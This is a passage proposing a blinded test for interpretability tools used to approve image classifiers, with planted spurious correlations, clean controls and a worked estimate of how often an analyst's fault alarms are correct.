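Anyone who wants to use one of these tools to approve classifiers should ask for a test in which the analyst does not know what the faults are. Another person trains, say, ten classifiers with planted correlations and ten without, then uses edited images to confirm which classifiers rely on the correlations planted in them. The planted correlations should involve objects, small marks and whole-image qualities such as blur. Some should affect only part of the training images, and some should make a class depend on the absence of a concept.

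Another person, the analyst, receives the 20 classifiers in random order without knowing how many are faulty. For each one, she either names a concept and the class it affects or reports no fault. If the concept is snow, "something about the background" should not count as a correct answer. A second analyst should do the same with only the predictions and the images, because some faults are visible without any explanation. If the first analyst misses a fault, she can try again after learning what it is. A tool that reveals the fault only then depends on the analyst guessing what to look for, and if it still doesn't reveal the fault, it cannot represent it.

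Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) apply part of this design to sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They test their method on data with and without planted correlations and find, for example, that a model predicts applause from laughter.

The classifiers without planted faults are essential for estimating how often an alarm is correct. Suppose the analyst finds 8 of the 10 planted faults and also reports a fault in 2 of the 10 clean classifiers. If 10 of every 100 classifiers have such a fault in practice, she would flag 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 clean ones, so fewer than a third of her alarms would be correct.

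Ten clean classifiers are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, since 2 false alarms out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. With 10 out of 50, the range is about 10% to 34%. Before counting an alarm as false, the auditor should test it by editing images. Abid and colleagues' control model, for example, had no planted link between birds and water, but it may have learned one anyway.
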